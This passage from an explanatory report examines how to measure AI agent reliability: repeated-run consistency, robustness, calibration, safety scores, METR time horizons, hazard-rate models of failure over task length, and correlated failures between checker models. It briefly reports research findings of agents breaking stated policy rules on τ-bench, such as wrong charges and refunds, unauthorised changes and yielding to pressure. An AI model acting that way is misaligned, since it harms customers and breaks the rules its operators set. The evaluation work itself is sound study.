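| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
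| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

GPT-5.5 is more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash but less consistent. The least accurate of the 15 models on GAIA has an accuracy of 12.9%, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 ties for the highest because it fails most questions every time. Rabanser and colleagues also found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that this is because large models have more ways to attempt a task.

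Outcome consistency also tends to come out too high with only five runs, because some runs agree by luck. The erratic agent would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.2 instead of 0.

### Robustness

Each of the three robustness metrics is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9.

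To test rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of hurried users, with abbreviations, typos and incomplete sentences. For the environment test, they changed names and formats in the data that tools return, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". For the fault test, they made each tool call fail with probability 0.2, mostly through timeouts, server errors and rate limits.

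Most agents handled faults and changed formats well. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their ordinary accuracy when tools failed. They handled rewording less well, with scores from 0.66 to 1.00, and the drops were generally larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that misunderstands a web question can start an entirely different search.

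The fault test is milder than the rate of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with a long outage. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they make to the agent's environment are also limited and leave out, for example, a new version of a tool's interface.

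### Predictability

After each attempt, the agent rates its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. If the agent is well calibrated, tasks it rates at 80 succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether successes get higher ratings than failures, and a score near 0.5 means the ratings are little better than random.

Suppose that an agent with 80% accuracy gives its decision on every insurance claim a confidence rating of 80. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings do not help the insurer decide which claims to check. Its Brier score is 0.84. If it rated the claims it got right at 95 and the others at 30, its Brier score would be 0.98, and a clerk could catch every error by reviewing the claims rated 30.

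Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it worsened in some of the newest models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.57, so a user learns little from its confidence ratings about which answers to doubt.

Some of the improvement in calibration may come from higher accuracy rather than better self-assessment. An agent that always claimed 100% confidence would get calibration and Brier scores equal to its accuracy. On τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash is 59.0% accurate and scores 0.60 on both metrics, while Gemini 3.5 Flash is 80.8% accurate and scores 0.81 and 0.82. The newer model could have scored higher just by getting more tasks right while remaining almost certain of everything. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence of real calibration, because its score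 of 0.88 on GAIA is far above its accuracy of 62.8%.

### Safety and the overall score

For the safety metrics, GPT-4o checks the record of each attempt for violations of stated rules. On τ-bench, the rules require the agent to check the customer's identity, charge and refund the right amounts, avoid unauthorised changes and resist pressure to break policy. Violations are weighted 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with violations and the average severity of those violations.

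Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that a high safety score can obscure serious violations. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, which is worse than a medium violation. Multiplying the two gives about 0.04, and subtracting that from 1 gives a safety score of 0.96.

Rabanser and colleagues average the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but treat safety as a separate requirement that an agent must meet. An agent that behaved safely in 99% of tasks and caused a catastrophe in the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99, and averaging that with the other scores would hide the danger further.

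They found that recent models break rules much less often than older ones, and that wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation. They describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but nine of the 15 agents on the dashboard have average harm scores below 0.5, which is worse than the score for a medium violation.

Their main conclusion is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Averaged over both benchmarks, the overall reliability score ranges from 0.69 for an agent with 16.7% accuracy to 0.87 for one with 74.6%. This comparison depends partly on the scales. The weakest agent already scores 0.92 for robustness, so that score could hardly rise. About three-quarters of the gap between the two agents comes from predictability. The overall score measures predictability only by the Brier score, which can rise with accuracy alone.

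Comparisons between successive models are stronger evidence. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Google's models did become more reliable on GAIA, with the overall reliability score rising from 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

In late November 2026, the dashboard had no model released after May, but a more recent model looks much more consistent in a different test. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. The model solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. That gives an accuracy of 87%, a pass^5 of 84% and an outcome consistency of 0.97. It behaves much like the steady agent. But the tasks differ from GAIA's, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the newer model.

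### Objections to the scores

One objection is that reliability scores will become redundant as models improve, because a perfect agent is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

An agent's average accuracy sets a minimum for its outcome consistency. If the accuracy is a, the minimum is (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy the minimum is 0.36, the erratic agent's score, and at 95% it is 0.81. Any model that met the insurer's target of 1 failure in 10,000 claims would score at least 0.9996, so the metric could not help the insurer choose between two such models. Robustness does not have this problem, because a model with high accuracy on the original wording can still have low accuracy on other wordings.

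Critics can also argue that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several routes may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can drop or reweight metrics that do not suit them. This is reasonable for individual metrics, but it weakens the case for ranking agents by a single overall score.

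The experiment also covers only two benchmarks and uses one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps, for each. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the ranking of coding agents reversed when the researchers changed the underlying model, and switching to a newer model helped one agent over twice as much as the rest. The scores of Rabanser and colleagues therefore describe particular combinations of model and scaffold. Their consistency metric also works in other settings. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applied it to whether agents reached a set score on four scientific tasks, and found an outcome consistency of 0.86 overall but only 0.73 for estimating the distance-related redshift of galaxies.

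Rabanser and colleagues warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy. However, Bjarnason and colleagues found that total benchmark scores varied at least as much at zero as at the recommended temperatures. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's accuracy fell from 31.4% at the recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero.

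Using GPT-4o to judge safety is harder to defend because its mistakes affect the scores. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and want people to validate future safety metrics. Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also distort scores, for example by making an agent that is rightly confident in a correct answer look overconfident. On all 50 τ-bench airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an accuracy of 52.8% and a calibration score of 0.56, but on the 26 corrected tasks these rise to 71.8% and 0.77.

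### How many tasks and runs to use

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks and more runs of each task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty that each choice reduces. If a tester draws M tasks at random from a larger population and runs each one N times, the variance of the measured accuracy is

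(τ² + w/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance in success probability between tasks, and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variance between runs of the same task.

The steady agent has a τ² of 0.16 and a w of 0, while the erratic agent has a τ² of 0 and a w of 0.16. With 26 tasks and one run each, the standard error of the accuracy is 7.8 percentage points for both. With five runs per task, it falls to 3.5 points for the erratic agent. It stays at 7.8 for the steady agent, because repeating a task whose result never changes adds no information, and only more tasks would reduce the error.

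For a fixed number of runs, running as many different tasks as possible once each gives the most precise estimate of accuracy. But a single run of a task cannot show whether an agent is consistent, and an unbiased estimate of pass^5 needs at least five runs of each task. A tester could run a large set of tasks once to measure accuracy and repeat a random subset to measure consistency.

The right measure of uncertainty also depends on what the tester wants to know. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of four runs each. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10 and had mixed results on the other 35. The usual formula, which treats all 512 runs in a session as independent, gives a standard error of 1.75 points. This overstates how much the result would change on the same tasks, for which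 the correct figure is about 1 point. It also understates the uncertainty about how well the agent would do on similar new tasks, for which the formula of Milletarì and Kundu gives about 3 points.

Many published comparisons are based on a single run of each task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times on all 500 repairs, and the highest and lowest scores for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A reported gain of 2 points from one run could therefore be luck. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs about 9 full runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 1 point requires about 36 runs of each. Testing on only one task requires even more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimated that detecting a model upgrade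 on its task would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart would take between 39 and 113.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks helps because differences in difficulty then affect both. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts the tasks that an agent solves in every run under one setting but not under the other, then uses McNemar's test to check whether the changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. Suppose that with a new prompt, the insurer's agent solves nine more test claims in every run but no longer solves three others in every run. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so the insurer would need to test more claims before concluding that the new prompt was more reliable.

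Five successes in five runs are also weak evidence, because by the zero-failure formula they show with 95% confidence only that the agent succeeds on that task at least 55% of the time. The tester must also decide what to do with runs in which the agent could not have succeeded, for example because its test computer had stopped. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* excludes such runs so that its results describe the agent and not the test equipment. The insurer could do the same when comparing models, but once a model is in use, it should count similar breakdowns as outages, since the customer still waits for a decision.

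## Modelling failure over the length of a task

The insurer's ordinary claims are short, separate demands, so a single probability of failure per claim describes them well. Suppose the insurer also wants an agent to investigate large losses, such as factory fires. A human investigator needs half an hour for the simplest cases and several days for the hardest. The insurer would learn little from an average failure rate, because an agent that succeeds at nearly all the half-hour cases may fail at most of the long ones.

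The survival function can also describe tasks if t is the length of a task instead of the age of a pump. R(t) is then the probability that the agent succeeds at a task of length t, and the hazard rate is the risk of failure per additional hour of task, given success up to that point. Researchers disagree about whether this rate rises, falls or stays level as a task goes on.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent's chance of success, estimated from a fitted curve, is 50%.

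For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a log-logistic curve to the results:

R(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for 12 hours, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The work must also be hard to split up. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

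By early 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In March, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The version of the test suite that METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

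In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. For example, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

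The human completion times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The measure is therefore better for tracking progress than for deciding how long an investigation the insurer can hand over.

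### A constant hazard rate

The simplest explanation for these curves came from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Success then declines exponentially with length, and the 50% horizon is a half-life:

R(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

An agent with a half-life of 12 hours succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks and a quarter of 24-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord suggests this happens because a task consists of a long series of subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and the agent has little ability to recover from a mistake.

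Under the model, the horizon for any success rate q is h × ln q / ln 0.5, where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months, so Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

Ord checked the model against METR's results for 170 tasks. The best agent in that data, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 is lower than the predicted 0.32, but Ord considered it within the margin of error. The model fit human results less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard rate would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord did not test the fit formally and described the evidence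 as suggestive.

### A declining hazard rate

In January 2026, Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, which means that the hazard rate falls over the course of a task. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton took this to mean that an agent, and even more so a person, becomes less likely to fail after getting through the early part of a task.

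Ord accepted the result less than two weeks later in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and concluded that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. For the same 50% horizon, a lower shape parameter means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, an agent with a shape parameter of 0.7 succeeds at 32% of 24-hour tasks and 82% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% and 89% under a constant hazard rate.

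The curves differ much more where a user needs high reliability. The next table shows the horizons each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 1/69 |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 3.4 hours | 6.5 minutes | 1/110 |
| Weibull, shape 0.7 | 2.4 hours | 1.7 minutes | 1/420 |
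| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 1/1,160 |

The data are not enough to determine which curve is right at a 99% success rate. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's log-logistic curve for another seven. Ord says that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. That gap looks too large for curves that agree over the middle of the data, because a Weibull curve of shape 0.6 and a log-logistic curve that matches it at the 20% and 80% success rates give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of about 4. An insurer that allowed the agent to work alone only on tasks within its 99% horizon would still get a different limit from each curve.

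METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. An agent would have to complete 299 tasks of a given length without a failure to demonstrate 99% success at that length by the zero-failure formula. Even the 80% horizon is partly an extrapolation. METR (2026) explains that its curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately, so an agent that improves on tasks it seldom completes can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

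### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

METR's curve compares success rates on one-hour tasks with those on different tasks that take two hours. It contains no information about when in a run the agent failed, so a falling hazard rate in such a curve does not show that any run becomes less likely to fail as it goes on.

Suppose that half of the insurer's investigations are hard for the agent, with a constant hazard rate of 1 failure per hour, and half are easy, with a constant rate of 0.1. Both kinds come in every length. For very short investigations, the pooled hazard rate is the average of the two, 0.55 per hour. Among two-hour investigations, the agent succeeds at 13.5% of the hard ones (e⁻²) and 81.9% of the easy ones (e^−0.2). Hard cases therefore make up only 14% of the successes, and the pooled hazard rate at two hours is

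0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23 per hour.

By five hours the pooled rate has fallen by four-fifths, to 0.11, although the rate within each investigation has not changed. Demographers have long known this effect and call the hidden differences between individuals "frailty". Ord described the effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper, before Hamilton's analysis.

METR's data show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about a third in every run, another third in none, and the rest in only some runs.

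The insurer needs only the pooled curve to predict how many of next month's investigations will succeed, provided the new cases resemble the old ones. The hazard rate within a run matters when the insurer decides how to organise the work. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of one-hour investigations of a certain kind. The insurer could give it a four-hour case whole, or divide the case into four one-hour pieces and start a fresh run for each. If the pieces join up perfectly and all four must succeed, the divided case succeeds 66% of the time (0.9⁴). So does the whole case if the hazard rate is constant. If the rate falls during a run, with a Weibull shape of 0.7, the whole case succeeds 76% of the time. If the rate rises, with a shape of 2, the whole case succeeds only 19% of the time.

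### What repeated runs can reveal

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a horizon curve alone cannot show which of these situations holds. The simplest case takes one line. Suppose every task has a constant hazard rate λ, and these rates vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/h. The average success rate at length t is then

∫ h e^(−hλ) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + t/h), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

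This is exactly METR's curve with β equal to 1. The pooled hazard rate falls with task length even though the hazard rate does not fall within any single task.

Zhao's general model gives each task a difficulty, Z, and a success probability of exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where t is the task's length, s is a fixed scale and k is the Weibull shape within a task. The hazard rate rises during a task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. The distribution of Z must be the same at every task length. Zhao showed that a log-logistic curve with steepness β is compatible with any k of at least β. A curve with a β of 0.8 could therefore come from falling, constant or rising hazard rates, and measuring the curve more precisely would not show which. Similarly, a fitted shape of 0.7 for one of Hamilton's Weibull curves shows only that k is at least 0.7. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates (k =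 1) and varying difficulty, a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a shape of 0.53.

Repeated runs of the same task supply the missing information. If two runs are independent, the probability that both succeed is the square of the probability that one does:

exp(−Z(t/s)^k)² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k).

Two successes on a task of length t are therefore as likely as one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over all tasks.

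With a constant hazard rate, k is 1 and the factor is 2, because two one-hour runs expose the agent to the same risk as one two-hour run. The insurer's mixture of easy and hard cases also gives a factor of 2. The agent succeeds in 64% of one-hour investigations, and two one-hour runs both succeed 48% of the time, the same as the success rate for a single two-hour investigation. The test thus detects constant hazard rates that cannot be seen in the pooled curve. The factor is below 2 if the hazard rate rises during a task, because two short runs avoid the riskier later part of a long one, and above 2 if the rate falls.

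Zhao applied the test to the individual runs in two public releases of METR's data, which contain 170 and 228 tasks. The releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent evidence. No model's 95% confidence interval fell entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard rate in any of the main analyses. The next table gives the number of leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) whose interval falls entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard rate.

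| Runs and tasks included | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs started in different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Too little data | 0 of 6 |

For GPT-5 in the first release, two successes on the same task were about as likely as one success on a task 1.2 times as long. With a constant hazard rate, the second task would have to be twice as long as the first. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the horizon for one success was about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon for four successes out of four. With a constant hazard rate, it would be four times as long.

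Two runs that start together may both fail because of the same faulty server, which looks like a rising hazard rate. The comparison between batches guards against this error, but correlation that extends across batches would still distort the result. The table also shows that the evidence in the second release weakens when Zhao separates tasks by how METR obtained their human times, and the reason is unclear.

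A larger difficulty is that METR observes each task at only one length. To interpret k as a change in risk during a run, Zhao has to assume that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Without that assumption, a k above 1 may mean only that difficulty grows faster than human working time. The steady agent of the previous section is an extreme case. Two runs of the same task always give the same result, so the factor is 1 and k is infinite, even if the risk within a run never rises. A sharp limit on what an agent can do would therefore produce the same pattern as errors that build up.

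Hamilton's curves are not evidence that agents become safer during a task, because constant or rising hazard rates could also have produced them. This negative result of Zhao's is much firmer than the positive result that the risk rises, which still needs to be tested in experiments that control the length of the task.

### Longer tasks and longer chains

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, built a set of 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by estimated human time into four groups of 99 and ran ten open-weight models three times on each. With a standard scaffold, the average success rates were:

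| Human time | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant risk per step would predict, but eight of the ten models did better than that prediction in the third group of tasks. The prediction uses their assumption that these tasks have about four times as many steps as those in the first group. Qwen3 30B, which did worse, succeeded at 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so a constant risk would give 0.758⁴, or 33%, in the third group. It succeeded at only 22.2%.

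The conclusion also depends on measuring task length in steps. Every task in the third group takes a human at least six times as long as any task in the first, so a constant hazard rate per minute would give Qwen3 30B a success rate of at most 19% on the third group, slightly below what it achieved.

The groups contain different tasks, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length. The kind of work had a large effect. With partial credit, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while scores on document tasks hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

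Some long tasks were also harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs in the shortest group and 25% in the longest. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to agents persisting in early errors, but errors have little time to build up before the first subtask is complete. Larger or harder subtasks would explain the difference at least as well. If so, the first hour of a long task is not like a one-hour task, contrary to what Zhao has to assume.

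Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, had more control over length. Mittal gave nine models artificial tasks that could have any number of steps, such as keeping account balances through a series of transactions. In the task closest to agent work, the model follows a hidden chain of links and has to inspect each one to find the next. The results for four of the models were:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
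|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

If the risk per step were constant, Qwen2.5-72B would succeed on at least 75% of 16-step chains, the square of its success rate on 8 steps. Its actual rate fell to 13%. A mixture of easy and hard chains cannot explain this drop, because mixing can only slow the decline. Either the risk rose along the chain, or long chains were harder from the first step. The percentages are consistent with only 15 attempts at each length, so the smaller gap for DeepSeek-V3 could be due to chance. These models are also far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the lengths at which they fail do not show where current agents would fail.

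Mittal offers different evidence for a rising hazard rate. Across long runs, the average share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. But a hazard rate has to be calculated only from runs that are still correct, and this average includes runs that had already gone wrong. Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered from an error. If a wrong balance makes every later balance wrong, the share of correct steps will fall even when the risk of a first error is constant.

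Mittal's "per-step reliability", r, is the probability that one step succeeds, so a task of H steps should succeed with probability r^H if steps are independent. Mittal gives an average r of 0.61 and uses it to project a success rate of 42% for tasks of 8 steps and 24% for tasks of 100. With that r, the formula gives 1.9% for 8 steps and practically zero for 100. Mittal does not explain how r was estimated or how the projections follow from it.

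Mittal may have calculated r^H separately for each combination of model and task and then averaged the results. Combinations with an r close to 1 would keep the average high at 100 steps, while the others would contribute almost nothing. That would be the mixture effect again, and the 24% would not describe any particular model. The insurer should not use 0.61 or the projections to plan its own work.

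Mittal ran the same tasks with the full history of earlier steps, with a shortened history, and with all the steps in a single message. As tasks got longer, success fell fastest with the shortened history. Presenting all the steps at once lowered success but did not change how quickly it fell with length. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps matters more than the amount of text. The shortened history may have left out information the model needed, so the result is stronger evidence against careless trimming than against shorter histories in general.

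### Watching for the moment of failure

Researchers can record the step at which each conversation fails and calculate the hazard rate directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) did this with a version of the marshmallow test, a psychological experiment on self-control. At each of 20 steps, an agent could either take a small reward and stop, which counted as a failure, or wait for a larger one at the end. The study tested eight models in 84,540 trials.

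About 6.2% of agents took the reward at the first step, and 17.6% had taken it by the end. After the first step, the hazard rate averaged only about 0.7% per step, so it was lower later in the run, at least in the pooled results.

Part of the decline in the hazard rate may still come from mixing agents with different tendencies to fail, since those most likely to fail would drop out early and leave the steadier ones. Bogdanov and colleagues told some agents to act as a child and others as an adult, and the odds of taking the reward at any given step were 8.65 times as high for the child. The pattern of failure also varied by model. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly level hazard rates, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak of failures early and another late, which a single Weibull curve cannot represent.

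The experiment is more like following a standing instruction than completing a long piece of work. For example, an insurer might tell its agent never to promise a payment during a conversation with a claimant. The agent could break the rule in any reply, but keeping it in one reply does not make the next more complicated.

### Different clocks and different failures

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they measure length. Suppose that an agent has a constant risk of failure per step, and that the number of steps in a task grows as t^0.7, where t is the time a person would take. A task that takes a person ten times as long then needs only about five times as many steps. Plotted against human time, the agent's success rate follows a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.7, so its hazard rate falls with human time even though it is constant per step.

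*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, 2026) gives direct evidence that the time a task takes humans is an uneven scale of its difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly with that logarithm elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

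However, the choice of scale cannot explain why Hamilton and Zhao reached different conclusions, because both used human time and METR's data. Their conclusions can both be true, since Hamilton found that the failure rate falls across the pooled tasks, while Zhao found that it may rise within one task after allowing for differences in difficulty.

The scale also does not explain the contrast between Mittal's chains and the marshmallow test, since both count steps. The contrast more likely comes from what carries over from one step to the next. An agent that follows a wrong link is then on the wrong path, whereas an agent that waits is in almost the same position as before. An agent investigating a factory fire could face both situations, because it has to build a chain of evidence and also keep to the insurer's rules. Its overall hazard rate could therefore start high, fall, and then rise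 as errors accumulate.

The insurer can find out by running the experiment that Zhao recommends. The insurer would cut each of a set of past investigations to several lengths, such as the work a person would do in the first half-hour, hour and two hours. The agent would attempt every version several times in separate batches, and an auditor would mark the first error in each run. Because the same investigation appears at every length, a change in the hazard rate could no longer come from comparing easy cases with hard ones.

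## Combining models, checks and hardware into one reliability figure

The insurer's model depends on a document reader, a policy database and the servers that run them, and the insurer may add a second model to check the first. To get one reliability figure for the whole system, the insurer has to combine the failure rates of these parts. Engineers have simple rules for doing this with pumps and circuits, but the rules assume that parts fail independently, and two models often fail on the same claims.

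### Parts in series and in parallel

Parts are in series if the system needs all of them. If they fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of theirs:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ.

Four parts that each handle 99.9% of claims correctly make a system that handles 99.6% correctly. Parts are in parallel if the system needs only one of them, so that it fails only when they all fail:

1 − R = (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₙ).

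If each of two pumps has a 1% chance of failing in a month, both fail in 1 month out of 10,000. Some systems, such as three computers that vote, need two of their three parts to work. If each part fails with probability q, the vote fails with probability 3q² − 2q³, or about 3 in 10,000 when q is 1%.

The same two models can be in parallel for one kind of failure and in series for another. Suppose the insurer pays a claim only if both models approve it. It then pays an invalid claim only if both models are wrong, but it refuses a valid claim if either model is wrong. If each model wrongly rejects 2% of valid claims, and they do so independently, the pair rejects almost 4% of them.

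*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that if parts tend to fail together, the series rule understates the system's reliability and the parallel rule overstates it. The overstatement is the dangerous error, and it occurs with redundancy, which people usually add to make a system safer.

### Why a spare copy is not a backup

A spare pump helps because a worn bearing in one pump doesn't affect the bearing in the other. But a spare copy of a model has the same weights, so if the first copy mistakes flood damage for storm damage on a given claim, the second will too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) make the same point about conventional programs in *Modelling software design diversity*: copying a program copies its design faults, so all the copies fail together when an input triggers one.

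A second copy of a program can sometimes keep running when the first fails, because many software failures happen only when the program is in a particular internal state, and two copies on loosely linked computers are rarely in the same state. In records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, paired copies survived 82% of the failures that software caused. Ammann and Knight reran a program on slightly altered input after it failed. Depending on the fault, the second attempt failed between 0% and 99% of the time.

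Because a language model's output can vary randomly between runs, a second run can similarly correct an error in the first. This often works for a claim the model gets wrong in half its runs, but never for one it always gets wrong.

A formula due to Eckhardt and Lee covers both cases, as well as programs by different developers. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* defines the difficulty of a demand x, written θ(x), as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. With Q(x) again the share of demand x in the operational profile, the probability that two separately developed programs both fail is

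Σ Q(x) θ(x)² = p² + the variance of θ(x),

where p is the average failure probability. The product rule gives only p², so it is right only if every demand is equally difficult. Suppose that 2% of excluded claims are so confusing that half of all models would pay them, and no model would pay the rest. Each model misses 1 excluded claim in 100 on average, but two of them both miss 50 in 10,000, not 1. This happens even if the developers have never met.

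### The insurer's second model

Suppose 100 of the insurer's 2,000 daily claims are excluded, and its model misses 1 in 100 of these. The insurer therefore makes one wrong payment a day, five times the target. It adds a checker with the same miss rate.

If the two models erred independently, both would miss 1 excluded claim in 10,000, and the insurer would make one wrong payment every 100 days. But if the checker misses 60% of the claims that the first model misses, both miss 60 in 10,000. The insurer then makes three wrong payments every five days, which is still too many to meet its target. It would meet the target only if the checker missed no more than 20% of the claims that the first model misses.

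The insurer needs to know the checker's miss rate on claims the first model has already gotten wrong. The checker's overall miss rate hardly matters here, and testing the checker alone cannot measure the rate the insurer needs.

### Programs by different authors

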